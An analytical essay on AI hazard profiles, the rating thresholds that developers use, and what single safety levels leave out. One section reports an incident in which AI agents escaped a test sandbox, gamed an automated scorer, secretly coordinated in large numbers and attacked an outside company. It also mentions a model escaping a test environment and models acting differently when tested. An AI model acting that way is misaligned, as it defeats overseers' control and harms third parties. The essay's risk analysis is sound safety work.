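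Taggart and Wilke (2025) tried to repair the method in *Warnings based on risk matrices*, designing a system for weather warnings at Australia's Bureau of Meteorology that uses a form of the highest-rating rule. For heavy rain in Sydney, a forecaster estimates the chances of more than 100, 150 and 200 mm in a day. Each estimate corresponds to a cell in the matrix, and the public gets the highest warning among those cells. Because the levels in the matrix never fall as likelihood or severity rises, a worse forecast cannot lead to a weaker warning.

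The categories overlap on purpose. Suppose they didn't, and a warning required at least a 10% chance in any one category. A forecast of 9% each for moderate, severe and extreme rain would produce no warning, while a forecast of 11% for moderate rain and nothing worse would produce one. Yet the total chance of dangerous rain is 27% in the first case and 11% in the second. Taggart and Wilke avoid this by asking for the chance of moderate rain *or worse*, which is 27% in the first case. Assessors of AI models could make the same mistake if they divided a domain into narrow skills and a model fell just short of the threshold on each.

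Good design can stop a coarse scale from contradicting its inputs, but a single level still doesn't show which input was responsible for it. Vatanpour and colleagues note that the international risk management standard lists the difficulty of comparing different kinds of consequence as one limitation of risk matrices. The same difficulty arises with frontier models, because their domains involve different kinds of consequence.

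Some critics want to replace ordered categories with numbers. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021), written by a team developing a fully quantitative tool called RISKEE, presents more cases of illogical rankings. For many AI hazards, however, nobody yet has reliable numbers to put into such a tool. The Public Health Agency of Canada used categories for pathogens because it also lacked reliable numbers.

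Evidence is mixed for the claim, also made by defenders, that coarse scales are easier to understand. In *How People Understand Risk Matrices*, Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues (2021) ran two online experiments with 2,699 participants in total and found that a matrix was not always better than plain text at presenting risks. People may also be tempted to treat the colour on a simple scale as the decision. Ball and Watt (2013), in *Further thoughts on the utility of risk matrices*, object to this habit because the best use of resources depends on much more than likelihood and consequence.

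### When the loss is harmless

A single level is good enough if the missing information would not have changed the decision, and counting bits does not show whether that is true. On the four-domain scale, an average rounded to the nearest whole number keeps 1.37 bits of the profile, slightly more than the 1.15 that the highest-domain rule keeps. But the average puts a model at (3, 0, 0, 0) in level 1, which would be a poor basis for most safety decisions.

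There is an exact test for this. Let h be a model's profile, L(h) its level and s(h) the right action for a model with that profile. Let g be a table that gives one action for each level. The level is sufficient for the decision if there is a table such that, for every profile,

s(h) = g(L(h))

A table can give the right action for every profile from its level alone if and only if all profiles that share a level call for the same action. If two profiles at the same level call for different actions, whichever action the table lists will be wrong for at least one of them.

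What is lost depends on the decision being made as well as the rule used to reduce the profile. A single level may be enough for deciding how well to guard a model's weights but useless for deciding which requests to block. The loss also depends on which profiles can occur. If no model reached 3 in one domain without reaching it in the others, the top level would contain only (3, 3, 3, 3), and one response would suit every model at that level.

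When a decision fails the test, the developer has to choose which kind of error to make. Suppose that each domain has its own set of safeguards, which a model needs exactly when its rating in that domain is 3. Of the 175 profiles at level 3, 108 need one set of safeguards, 54 need two, 12 need three and one needs all four.

The cautious policy is to apply all four sets of safeguards to every model at level 3. This leaves no grave hazard without safeguards, but only one of the 175 profiles needs all four sets. Across those profiles, the policy applies 700 sets, of which 444 (63%) are unnecessary. Legitimate users bear much of the burden. For example, a filter may block a vaccine researcher's questions even though the model's only grave hazard is hacking.

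A developer might instead choose safeguards that suit the most familiar danger, attaching only the biology safeguards to level 3 because it first met that level in biology. These would be the right safeguards for the 27 profiles in which biology is the only domain rated 3, but the other 148 of the 175 would lack at least one set they need. Of those 148, 111 don't need the biology safeguards. For example, a model at (0, 3, 0, 0) would refuse to discuss pathogens, even though it couldn't give useful help with them, and would still help someone break into a power company.

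## How far do the domains diverge in real models?

How much information a single safety level leaves out depends on which hazard profiles real models have. One source of evidence is developers' ratings, which show what thresholds each model has crossed and when, though some thresholds are much harder to reach than others. Another is statistical studies of test scores, which measure how closely abilities rise together, but most of the tests have little to do with severe harm.

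### Threshold crossings since 2025

OpenAI's models provide the longest record, because the company has rated them on the same two levels, High and Critical, since April 2025. In July 2025 it treated ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can operate a computer, as High in the biological and chemical domain. This was a precaution, as OpenAI had no definite evidence that the model could help a novice make a weapon. The first model it treated as High in cyber was GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, in February 2026.

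OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated August 7, said the company could not yet rule out that GPT-6 Astra was Critical in cyber. By September 1, OpenAI had run more tests and concluded that it was. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model OpenAI had released to the public with a High rating in AI self-improvement, its name for the AI research domain.

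The table also includes two Anthropic models. "Treated as High" means OpenAI applied the safeguards for the High level, sometimes without being sure the model had reached it.

| Model | Date | Biological and chemical | Cyber | AI research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT agent | July 2025 | Treated as High | High not reached | High not reached |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | February 2026 | Treated as High | Treated as High | High not reached |
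| GPT-5.6 Sol | Mid-2026 | Treated as High | Treated as High | High not reached |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | Treated as High; Critical not reached | Critical reached | High not reached |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | November 2026 | High reached | Critical reached | High not reached |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | High reached | Critical reached | High reached |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | September 2026 | Known weapons reached; novel weapons not reached | No threshold | Not reached |
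| Claude Mythos 5.2 | November 2026 | Known weapons reached; novel weapons not reached | No threshold | Not reached |

OpenAI's models have crossed the thresholds at different times. They reached High in biology first, in cyber seven months later, and in AI research nine months after that. Their cyber rating rose from High to Critical in seven months, while their biology rating has stayed at High for sixteen.

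The profiles are also more orderly than we would expect by chance. If we write each rating as 0 for below High, 1 for High and 2 for Critical, in the order biology, cyber, AI research, then ChatGPT agent is (1, 0, 0), GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.6 Sol are (1, 1, 0), GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol are (1, 2, 0), and GPT-6.2 Astra is (1, 2, 1). Three domains with three levels allow 27 profiles, but these six models have only four. In the order listed, each profile is at least as high as the previous one in every domain, so no two models are like Alder and Birch, each of which is rated higher than the other in some domain.

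For these six models, a single number from 1 to 4 that counted the steps climbed would identify each profile exactly. The highest-domain rule rates the four profiles High, High, Critical and Critical, so it can't distinguish the first from the second or the third from the fourth. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Sol and GPT-6.2 Astra came out on the same day with the same ratings in cyber and biology, and that only their ratings for AI research differ. OpenAI's old overall score would have been Critical for both.

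Six models from one company are a small sample, though, and one would expect a ladder from a developer that builds each model on the methods of the last. A company that specialised in biology could take the same steps in a different order.

### Why the dates are hard to compare

The seven-month gap between the two crossings depends on where OpenAI set each threshold, so it doesn't measure how far apart the two abilities are. If OpenAI had defined High in cyber as it did in biology, as meaningful help for a novice with a known kind of attack, its models would probably have reached it much earlier, and the gap might have disappeared or reversed.

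The dates also depend on how cautious the company was. A precautionary rating comes earlier than one based on proof, and OpenAI's first High ratings in biology and cyber were both precautionary. A release date is also only the latest date by which a model had an ability. OpenAI described GPT-6.2 Astra as its first *externally released* model at High in AI self-improvement, so an internal model may have reached that level earlier.

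Thresholds can also change. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists revised thresholds for automated research and novel weapons among the changes since the previous report. Two models that were below a threshold at different times may therefore have been judged against different thresholds.

Comparing models across companies is even harder. In the AI research column, GPT-6.2 Astra is over OpenAI's threshold and Claude Mythos 5.2 is under Anthropic's. But OpenAI's threshold is much lower, so a model could easily exceed it and still fall below Anthropic's.

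### Anthropic's and Google's models

Anthropic's ratings have changed less than OpenAI's. On September 1, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.1 was over its threshold for known weapons and, with some uncertainty, that it was not over the threshold for novel weapons. Claude Opus 5.5, released later that month, had the same two results. Anthropic has not declared any of these models over its threshold for AI research.

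Mythos 5.2 followed in November, and Anthropic also placed it below the thresholds for novel weapons and AI research. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the newsletter writer thezvi agreed with the weapons decision but not the AI research one. A few days earlier METR, an organisation that tests frontier models, had estimated that AI was speeding up research and development inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. Anthropic's threshold is a doubling of the pace of AI progress. The estimate was for a newer internal model, so it doesn't prove that Mythos 5.2 crossed the threshold, but thezvi considered the two models close in capability and thought Anthropic had no grounds for confidence that it hadn't. If METR's estimate is roughly right, "cannot rule out" looks like a fairer entry for AI research than "not reached".

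A rating can also stay the same while the underlying test results change a lot. In one of Anthropic's biology exercises, expert teams worked on stand-in problems with the model's help, and graders estimated how long it would take to reproduce the work without it. Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2 are in the same cell of the table, but the estimate was 8.4 working days for Opus 5.5 and 15 for Mythos 5.2. The plans were still poor, and no team has yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

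The table gives no cyber result for Anthropic because its policy has no cyber threshold, but its models do have cyber capabilities. Anthropic called Mythos 5.1 and its more restricted counterpart, Fable 5.1, the strongest models in cyber it had released, and Mythos 5.1 substantially outperformed Claude Opus 5 on almost all the cyber tests Anthropic reported.

Autonomy has no column because neither company publishes a rating for it that would fit. The closest is Anthropic's assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models. Anthropic raised it from "very low" to "low" for Mythos 5.1 because recent incidents during cyber tests had made the company less certain of how its models behave. This assessment covers risk after safeguards, so it could change even if the model's abilities stayed the same.

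The October 2026 *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* from Google gives separate conclusions on CBRN weapons for the severe threshold (CCL) and the lower threshold (TCL). According to thezvi's *Gemini 4 Argon*, Google said in its summary that it could not rule out that the model had reached several thresholds. This is weaker than a finding that the model has reached them, and it would be misleading to count it as a crossing alongside Astra's. Later that month, Kavukcuoglu (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon*, presented a newer Google model as state of the art in cybersecurity, but that describes the model's usefulness and doesn't place it above or below a threshold.

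### Scores between the thresholds

Test scores show more detail than ratings because they can change without crossing a threshold. The best comparison is between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, since OpenAI and its outside testers ran the same tests on both. The figures in the table come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

| Domain | Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | Working out how software functions without its source code, in up to four tries | 68.7% | 99.2% |
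| Cyber | Breaking into software like that used in OpenAI's own systems | 1 of 22 | 10 of 22 |
| Cyber | Finding and exploiting flaws in real software and hardware | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |
| Cyber | Long attack scenarios solved at least once | 6 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Biology | Predicting which altered virus shells will assemble (rank correlation) | 0.529 | 0.528 |
| Biology | Predicting which bat coronaviruses can enter which animals' cells (composite score) | 0.43 | 0.42 |
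| Biology | Predicting how mutations change a human protein (R²) | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Biology | Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 66.5% | 65.9% |
| Biology | Rebuilding biological AI models from published papers | 69% | 83% |

These units aren't comparable, so we can't say that cyber rose three times as much as biology, but the direction of each change is easier to compare. All four cyber scores rose steeply, while three of the five biology scores were flat or fell slightly. OpenAI also has a fourth test for Critical in biology, on how viruses and bacteria evolve together, and Astra scored below the company's provisional threshold on all four biology tests. In AI research, Astra solved 78% of a set of real bugs from OpenAI's experiments, which was a meaningful improvement on Sol but below the threshold for High.

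The second of the two biology scores that rose is for rebuilding an AI model from a paper, which requires an agent to write code, run it and fix what breaks over many hours. The cyber tests reward similar work. SecureBio, the non-profit that ran the test, also found that Astra was the first model to design usable proteins within the limits on time and computing power. On another of SecureBio's tests, however, Astra's score fell from 67.6% to 61.6%. A plausible explanation is that OpenAI made the model much better at long technical work on a computer, which carried over to the parts of biology that resemble programming.

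The next step, from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra, had a different pattern. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reported that in an OpenAI test on recently disclosed flaws in Chrome and its V8 engine, the share of attempts in which the model ran its own code rose from 31.5% to 53.5%. In biology, thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reported that results fell slightly on the tests for High and rose slightly on the tests for Critical. The big change was in AI research, where the model's score for speeding up the training of a small language model jumped.

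Outside testers did not all agree with this picture. Sequitur Research found large improvements in biology, while SecureBio found some gains and some losses. In cyber, the security firm Irregular saw no improvement over GPT-6 Astra, although OpenAI's own test found a large one. When two groups disagree about whether a model improved in a single domain, a small difference between domains is weak evidence that they diverge. From OpenAI's figures, I think the contrast between cyber and biology in Astra's scores is too large to be explained by such disagreement, at least for cyber, where every test agreed.

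The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates frontier models, tests each domain with its own set of tasks. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) shows performance rising in cyber, self-replication, and biology and chemistry, but from different starting points and at different speeds. The average success rate on apprentice-level cyber tasks had risen from about 10% in early 2024 to 50%, while success on self-replication tests rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. In biology and chemistry, models had already overtaken experts with doctorates at troubleshooting laboratory experiments.

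Cyber capabilities have since advanced faster than AISI expected. AISI spent five months building a simulated company network and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into it. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on every attempt, but GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run it finished. GPT-6.2 Astra then succeeded in all twelve of its attempts, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

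### One factor behind most test scores

Statisticians who look at many tests at once find much less divergence. They usually use principal component analysis, which takes a table with a row for each model and a column for each test and finds the weighted sum of the columns that varies most from model to model. This sum is the first component. If it accounts for nearly all the variation, one number per model is enough to reconstruct most of the table. With ten unrelated tests of equal variance, it would account for only about a tenth of the variation.

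*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) applied this to about 80 openly available models and a set of standard tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming. The first component accounted for about 80% of the variation and the first three for about 97%. *Safetywashing* (Ren and colleagues, 2024) found that the first component accounted for about 75% of the variation and used it as a general capability score. Models with high general scores also did well on one of the other tests the paper checked, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity.

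Both studies are old by the standards of the field, and their models were far weaker than today's. The research organisation Epoch AI has kept the idea up to date with its Capabilities Index, which gives each model a single number, C, and each test a difficulty, D, and a slope, a. The expected score on a test is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

so a model whose capability equals the test's difficulty should get half marks, and a stronger one should get more. The index can link models that never took the same tests, as long as other models connect them. But the formula assumes a single dimension from the start, so a good ranking from it is not evidence that a second dimension is missing.

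Some evidence points to a second dimension. In *Revealing the Structure of Language Model Capabilities*, Burnell and colleagues (2023) studied 29 models on 27 tasks and found that three factors (reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling) described the results better than a single factor. Greg Burnham of Epoch later found that, after general capability, the next component separated models good at long computer tasks but weaker at vision and mathematics from models with the opposite strengths. Anthropic's Claude models were at one end. This dimension could matter for hazard because long computer tasks are central to cyber and autonomy but less central to answering a virologist's questions.

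A general index can miss differences between models in a single domain, as GPT-6.2 shows. On OpenAI's version of the Capabilities Index, thezvi found a very small gap between Sol and Astra, although the two have different ratings in AI research. Epoch's original index put GPT-6.2 Astra level with Claude Fable 5.2, which shares its underlying model with Mythos 5.2.

### How both findings can be true

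A first component of 80% sounds as if it leaves little room for divergence, but it leaves quite a lot. Suppose that an assessor has k domain scores, scaled to equal variance, and that every pair of them has the same positive correlation, ρ. The first component's share is then

share = (1 + (k − 1)ρ) / k

With four domains and a share of 80%, the correlation ρ is 0.73. Its square, 54%, is the proportion of variation in one domain's scores that another domain's scores predict. Cyber scores alone would therefore leave nearly half of the variation in biology scores unexplained.

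The choice of models also affects the result. Suppose each domain score is the sum of a general ability and an independent, domain-specific part with a variance of 1. In a sample that runs from tiny models to the best in the world, general ability might have a variance of 16. The correlation between two domains is then 16/17, or 0.94, and the first component's share is 96%. If the sample includes only the leading models, the variance of general ability might be 1. The correlation then drops to 0.5 and the share to 63%, even though the domain-specific parts vary as much as before.

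The numbers are invented, but the effect is standard and applies directly to frontier models. A study that includes weak models mostly measures the difference between weak and strong ones. Safety ratings concern a few strong models of similar ability, and among those the differences between domains matter more.

Thresholds can be months apart even without any divergence at all. If general ability g rises over time and a domain's score is α + βg, with β positive, the model crosses that domain's threshold T when

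g = (T − α) / β

Suppose a general factor, g, rises by one point a month, and the biology and cyber scores both equal g. If the biology threshold is 5 and the cyber threshold is 12, the scores cross their thresholds seven months apart, even though they are perfectly correlated. So OpenAI's sequence of dates is compatible with one general factor and thresholds at different heights.

Astra's scores are harder to explain by a single factor that raises every domain. A model that improved so much in cyber should then have improved in all of biology too, unless the biology tests were insensitive or the model performed below its ability. Some of the flat results may well have such explanations. But a developer can also train for a particular domain, and programming has been an obvious target because it is commercially valuable and easy to check automatically. Most likely, a large shared factor raises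 all the domains over several years, while training choices move some of them ahead for months at a time.

### Willingness is a separate measurement

Tests of whether a model refuses dangerous requests cannot show how far its abilities diverge across domains, because a model may refuse a task it could do or attempt one and fail. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, even though Astra is much better at hacking in OpenAI's tests. Infobae reported that the GPT-6.2 models resisted jailbreaks less well than Astra in early tests. Their cyber ability was still higher than Astra's in OpenAI's tests.

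Putting refusal scores into a factor analysis with capability scores would therefore mix a model's tendency to refuse with its ability. Ren and colleagues found that scores on some safety tests rose with general capability and others did not. This helps researchers interpret the tests, but it isn't evidence about whether a model that is good at hacking is also good at biology. Developers try to separate ability from refusal by testing "helpful-only" versions of a model, which they have not trained to refuse. OpenAI used such versions for several of the biology tests on Astra.

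### Models with one dangerous domain

The domains diverge most clearly in models outside the frontier, such as biological design tools. These are AI models trained on data such as DNA or protein sequences instead of ordinary text. Such a tool can propose a new protein, but it cannot write a phishing email or plan an attack on a power company. Whatever its rating in biology, it would rate at the bottom of the scale in cyber, autonomy and AI research.

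According to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*, researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute used Evo 1 and Evo 2, which are language models for genomes, to design complete genomes for bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. Sixteen of the designs became working viruses that killed *E. coli*. These viruses don't infect people, and Evo 2's developers left viruses of humans, animals and plants out of its training data. The hazard is what a similar model could do if trained on different data. Even a fairly small model, fine-tuned on detailed biological data, can pose this hazard, so computing-power thresholds that catch every frontier model might miss it.

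OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra against Ledidi, a free program made for designing DNA sequences to which particular proteins will bind. Astra won only 11% of the 550 tasks. OpenAI has since retired the test, partly because another computer model judged the designs and nobody checked them in a laboratory. Even so, the result fits poorly with a single ranking of models by danger, because a free program with no cyber ability did better on this one test than a model rated Critical in cyber.

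These tools are not general-purpose models, so they don't show that a frontier model could be dangerous in biology alone. A frontier model tuned for biology, such as OpenAI's GPT-Rosalind-6, is a closer test. The *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) has separate sections on cyber and AI self-improvement as well as biology. OpenAI does not assume that specialising a general model removes its other skills.

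General models can also operate the specialised ones. In the test on virus shells, Astra used data from a protein model called ESM and reached a correlation of 0.528, while a simple baseline using a version of ESM scored 0.288. An agent that can install, run and combine such tools gains some of their biological ability through its skill with software. This is another reason to expect ability in the domains to rise together, and it makes a low biology rating less reliable for a model that is already very good at programming.

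## What does a list of separate domain levels miss?

A hazard profile keeps the domain ratings that a single level discards, but people can still misjudge a model if they read those ratings one at a time. Abilities in two domains may be more dangerous together than separately. The developer may also have left out an important domain, or based one rating on direct tests and another on very little evidence.

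### Abilities that combine

Cyber and autonomy are the clearest example of two abilities that make each other more dangerous. Here are three invented models, rated from 0 to 3:

| Model | Cyber | Autonomy | What it could do | Safeguards it needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazel | 2 | 0 | Help an attacker who directs every step | Misuse filters |
| Maple | 0 | 2 | Work alone for days, but not get past a locked system | Logs of its actions |
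| Oak | 2 | 2 | Break out of a test environment and keep going without instructions | Misuse filters, logs and an isolated network |

A developer who chose safeguards one domain at a time would add filters to Oak for its cyber rating and logs for its autonomy rating. Oak would not get the isolated network, since neither rating alone requires one. The highest-domain rule doesn't help either, because it puts all three models at level 2.

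The developer needs a joint threshold, which a model meets only through a combination of ratings in two or more domains. If c is the cyber rating and a is the autonomy rating, the rule for Oak is

isolated network required if c ≥ 2 and a ≥ 2

or, equivalently, if min(c, a) ≥ 2. A threshold on the total, c + a ≥ 4, would also catch Oak, but it would treat a model at (3, 1) in the same way, although that model is an expert hacker that needs a person to steer it. The minimum works better here because escaping and carrying on alone takes both abilities.

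Oak's profile already contains both numbers, so the developer can add this rule without running new tests, whereas someone who knew only that Oak was at level 2 would need new tests to add it.

In Canada's decision tree for pathogens, transmissibility matters mainly when pathogenicity is high. The risk from a model's cyber skill doesn't depend on autonomy in that way, but autonomy adds a second route to harm.

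Developers have started to account for this. OpenAI's reporting rule for long-range autonomy and Anthropic's threshold for misaligned AI are both joint thresholds. Autonomy is also part of OpenAI's highest cyber rating, Critical. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra that rating because the model could attack well-protected systems "without a person guiding each step". Testing cyber skill and autonomy together gives better evidence than testing each separately. But a rating of High doesn't show whether a model fell short of Critical because it lacked skill or because it lacked autonomy.

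### A rating that makes the others go out of date

AI research ability interacts with every other domain because it could bring on the other threats sooner, as Anthropic warns. A model at (1, 1, 1, 3) may be no more dangerous to a hospital today than one at (1, 1, 1, 0), but its successors may become dangerous much sooner.

Suppose a developer reviews its ratings every six months, and its models would reach a biology threshold in 12 months at the usual pace. The developer would have a review at the halfway point and could prepare. If AI research doubled the pace, the models would reach the threshold in six months, at the time of the first review.

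A joint threshold on today's ratings would not solve this, because the other ratings may all still be low. The developer could instead give each rating an expiry date and bring the dates forward when progress speeds up. In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that its test for a doubled pace measures the overall rate of progress, so AI tools that only offset a slowdown from other causes would not meet it. The overall rate is a suitable measure for setting expiry dates, because ratings go out of date only as fast as models improve.

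### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack, with reduced safeguards, in an environment meant to keep them off the internet. The models got out, broke into parts of OpenAI's own research systems, and then attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) attributes the incident mainly to an internal research model comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, and describes the models' actions as misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks.

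Two earlier cases help separate cyber skill from autonomy. *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident* (Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien) compares the attack with a 2025 Chinese state-sponsored spying campaign in which Claude carried out most of the operations but people directed it. It also discusses Claude Mythos Preview, which escaped from a test environment after a simulated user told it to, but then did not hack anyone outside. All three cases involved considerable cyber skill, but only OpenAI's agents chose an outside target and attacked it without anyone asking them to.

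The agents' persistence helps to explain why they went so far. OpenAI itself called one of the models the "highly-persistent internal model". The fullest outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. Many of the agents had been given tasks that were accidentally impossible, and they looked for ways to make the automatic scorer pass them anyway. METR concluded that the attack on Hugging Face grew out of this effort, and that the agents were mainly trying to understand how the scorer worked.

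METR found that coordination also let the agents reach milestones they could not have reached alone. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack. One agent assigned work to many others. Some agents risked their own tasks to run experiments whose results would help the group.

A simple calculation shows why testing one agent at a time can understate what a group can do. If each agent has a probability p of making some useful discovery, the probability that at least one of n independent agents makes it is

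1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each agent has a 0.5% chance of success, a single agent will almost certainly fail, but 700 agents have a 97% chance that at least one succeeds, and that agent can tell the rest. Copies of the same model tend to have the same blind spots, so the real advantage is probably smaller.

OpenAI's ratings would not have shown most of this in advance. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, had the same cyber rating as GPT-5.3-Codex, and the company's three main categories include no rating for persistence or coordination. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) lists the incident and Astra's possible Critical rating as two separate developments.

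METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI, looked mainly at one week of activity, and relied heavily on AI agents they described as often unreliable to analyse the transcripts. Their conclusions about why the agents under investigation acted as they did are therefore less certain than their rough count of how many took part. The investigation did not cover earlier incidents during training. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, an article from a Washington think tank, cites a timeline in which agents had already coordinated in a similar way weeks earlier. OpenAI fixed the immediate flaws, but the agents rebuilt their channel within days.

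### Models that use other models

Hazards can also combine across models with separate profiles. A biological design tool can propose a protein but can't explain to a beginner what to do with it, while a chatbot may explain laboratory methods well but design proteins poorly. Each could deserve a low biology rating when tested alone.

*Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*, a PLOS Computational Biology paper by Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues, describes language models and biological models as complementary. A language model could let less experienced researchers use complex biological tools, and either kind can be connected to an automated laboratory. When the paper was written, none of the small studies in the field had measured how "stacking" these systems changes the risk. Testers also need different methods for each kind, because the question banks that suit a chatbot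 don't work on a model that reads and writes genetic sequences.

The paper identifies a gap in the evidence but doesn't show how large the combined hazard is, and physical work still limits that hazard. According to CSIS, the researchers who used genome models to design working bacteriophages had to chemically synthesise and test nearly 300 candidates to get 16 viable ones, and they needed expert staff, specially tuned models and extensive laboratory screening. For now, such combinations probably help a well-equipped laboratory more than a novice. A biology rating would still be more informative if the developer stated which other tools the model could use during the tests.

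### Which domains are on the list?

In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the categories it rates. Five months later Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation, which overlaps heavily with persuasion. A model that was very good at changing people's minds could therefore reach a threshold at Google DeepMind without that ability appearing in its profile at OpenAI.

*Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out five criteria for the categories OpenAI tracks: the risk should be plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. OpenAI decided that persuasion did not fit these criteria. It planned to address persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, restrictions on political campaigning, and investigations of misuse, and it argued that many of the problems needed society-wide solutions.

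*Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) explains that Google added manipulation to its framework because someone could misuse a highly manipulative model to cause harm on a severe scale. The new threshold builds on the company's research into how AI manipulates people, so Google had a method to develop, unlike OpenAI, which had criteria to apply.

OpenAI and Google may disagree less about the danger of manipulation than their lists suggest. Google also expects this harm to develop relatively slowly, but the companies differ on whether a slow harm belongs in the profile. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, thezvi found OpenAI's argument unconvincing because persuasion by much more capable models may not stay ordinary and reversible. That possibility is a good reason to keep checking a domain that a developer has excluded, even if today's models would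 rate low in it.

The list also depends on how much harm a developer counts as severe. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, which covers its legal duties, counts risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident. That threshold is far lower than the one in the Preparedness Framework. The governance framework has no levels for manipulation. OpenAI calls its approach exploratory and thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand.

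Readers can easily mistake a missing domain for a low rating. Without the persuasion category, GPT-4o would have been rated Low in every domain in 2024, and Low overall. A single level has the same weakness, because no rule for combining ratings can include a domain that nobody rated.

A fixed list also cannot include dangers that nobody has thought of yet. OpenAI's original framework had a workstream for finding "unknown unknowns", new kinds of risk that did not fit its categories. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, thezvi criticised the company for dropping this in favour of revising the framework once a new risk becomes known. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria and found that most companies scored near zero on commitments to identify previously unknown risks. The scores cover written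 commitments, so some companies may do more than they promise.

### Where does a tendency to misbehave belong?

Capability is what a model can do, and propensity is what it tends to do when it has a choice. A model with no bad tendencies can still be dangerous, for example by obeying a criminal, while a badly behaved model may be too weak to do much damage. Propensity matters most when no human is trying to cause harm, as in the Hugging Face incident.

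A model's propensity to misbehave doesn't fit neatly into a hazard profile. Training can change a model's behaviour while leaving its knowledge of hacking almost untouched, and the same model may behave well on an ordinary task but cheat on an impossible one. A high capability rating describes what the model can do under favourable conditions, whereas a propensity rating would have to specify the conditions and how often the behaviour occurs in them.

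Another option is to count good behaviour as a safeguard, and therefore as part of risk. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) takes roughly this approach, listing model alignment beside sandboxing, blocking safeguards and monitoring. But this safeguard is part of the model. If someone steals the weights, an outside filter no longer applies, but the model keeps its tendencies, at least until the thief retrains it.

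A separate entry for behaviour beside the capability ratings would probably be most useful, because averaging it into them would let good behaviour hide a dangerous ability. This entry would need strong evidence. If a model misbehaves in none of 300 independent test runs, its true rate of misbehaviour could still be as high as about 1%, at the usual 95% confidence level. If a developer then launched 20,000 agents, a scale similar to OpenAI's July tests, around 200 could misbehave. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test.

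Counts of known incidents cannot fill this gap. OpenAI has introduced a scheme to disclose unexpected behaviour by its models, starting with six cases that include unauthorised actions and hidden errors. According to LBCI's *أوبن إيه آي تتعهد بكشف انحرافات الذكاء الاصطناعي*, the company warned that these cases do not necessarily show how often such behaviour occurs.

### Ratings with unequal evidence

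Cyber ability is unusually easy to test because the test can closely resemble the harm. A tester gives the model real software and checks whether it finds a flaw. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* gives an example from November 2026. OpenAI said its researchers had used GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised model, to find 81 previously unknown flaws in Mozilla's Firefox browser that Mozilla classified as high severity. Such results need little interpretation, but they don't show how a model would fare against a company whose staff were fighting back.

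In biology, the last steps happen in a laboratory, where carrying out even a feasible plan is much harder than writing it. CSIS cites a study in which non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible plan for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. If 10% of the internet group had succeeded, for example, about 34% of the group with the model would have.

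Hong and others tested practical laboratory work in a randomised trial of 153 novices, published in February 2026. Of those who could use AI models from mid-2025, 5.2% completed the main series of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those who had only the internet. If the groups were about equal in size, four people with the models and five without them completed the series. The trial found no significant benefit from the models on this outcome.

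The trial had too few successes to show that the models gave no help. A rough 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about nine percentage points worse with AI to six points better, so the models could have nearly doubled the success rate without the trial detecting it. The researchers would have needed more than 300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6%. The result is also weak evidence about later models such as GPT-6 Astra. A trial with people in a laboratory takes far longer than a cyber test, so developers have usually released stronger models by the time the results appear.

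A developer could have good evidence for a High rating in cyber and only indirect evidence for a High rating in biology, but the two entries in the list would look identical. Each rating needs a date, the main evidence and a stated level of confidence, which CDC's experts also give when they score flu viruses.

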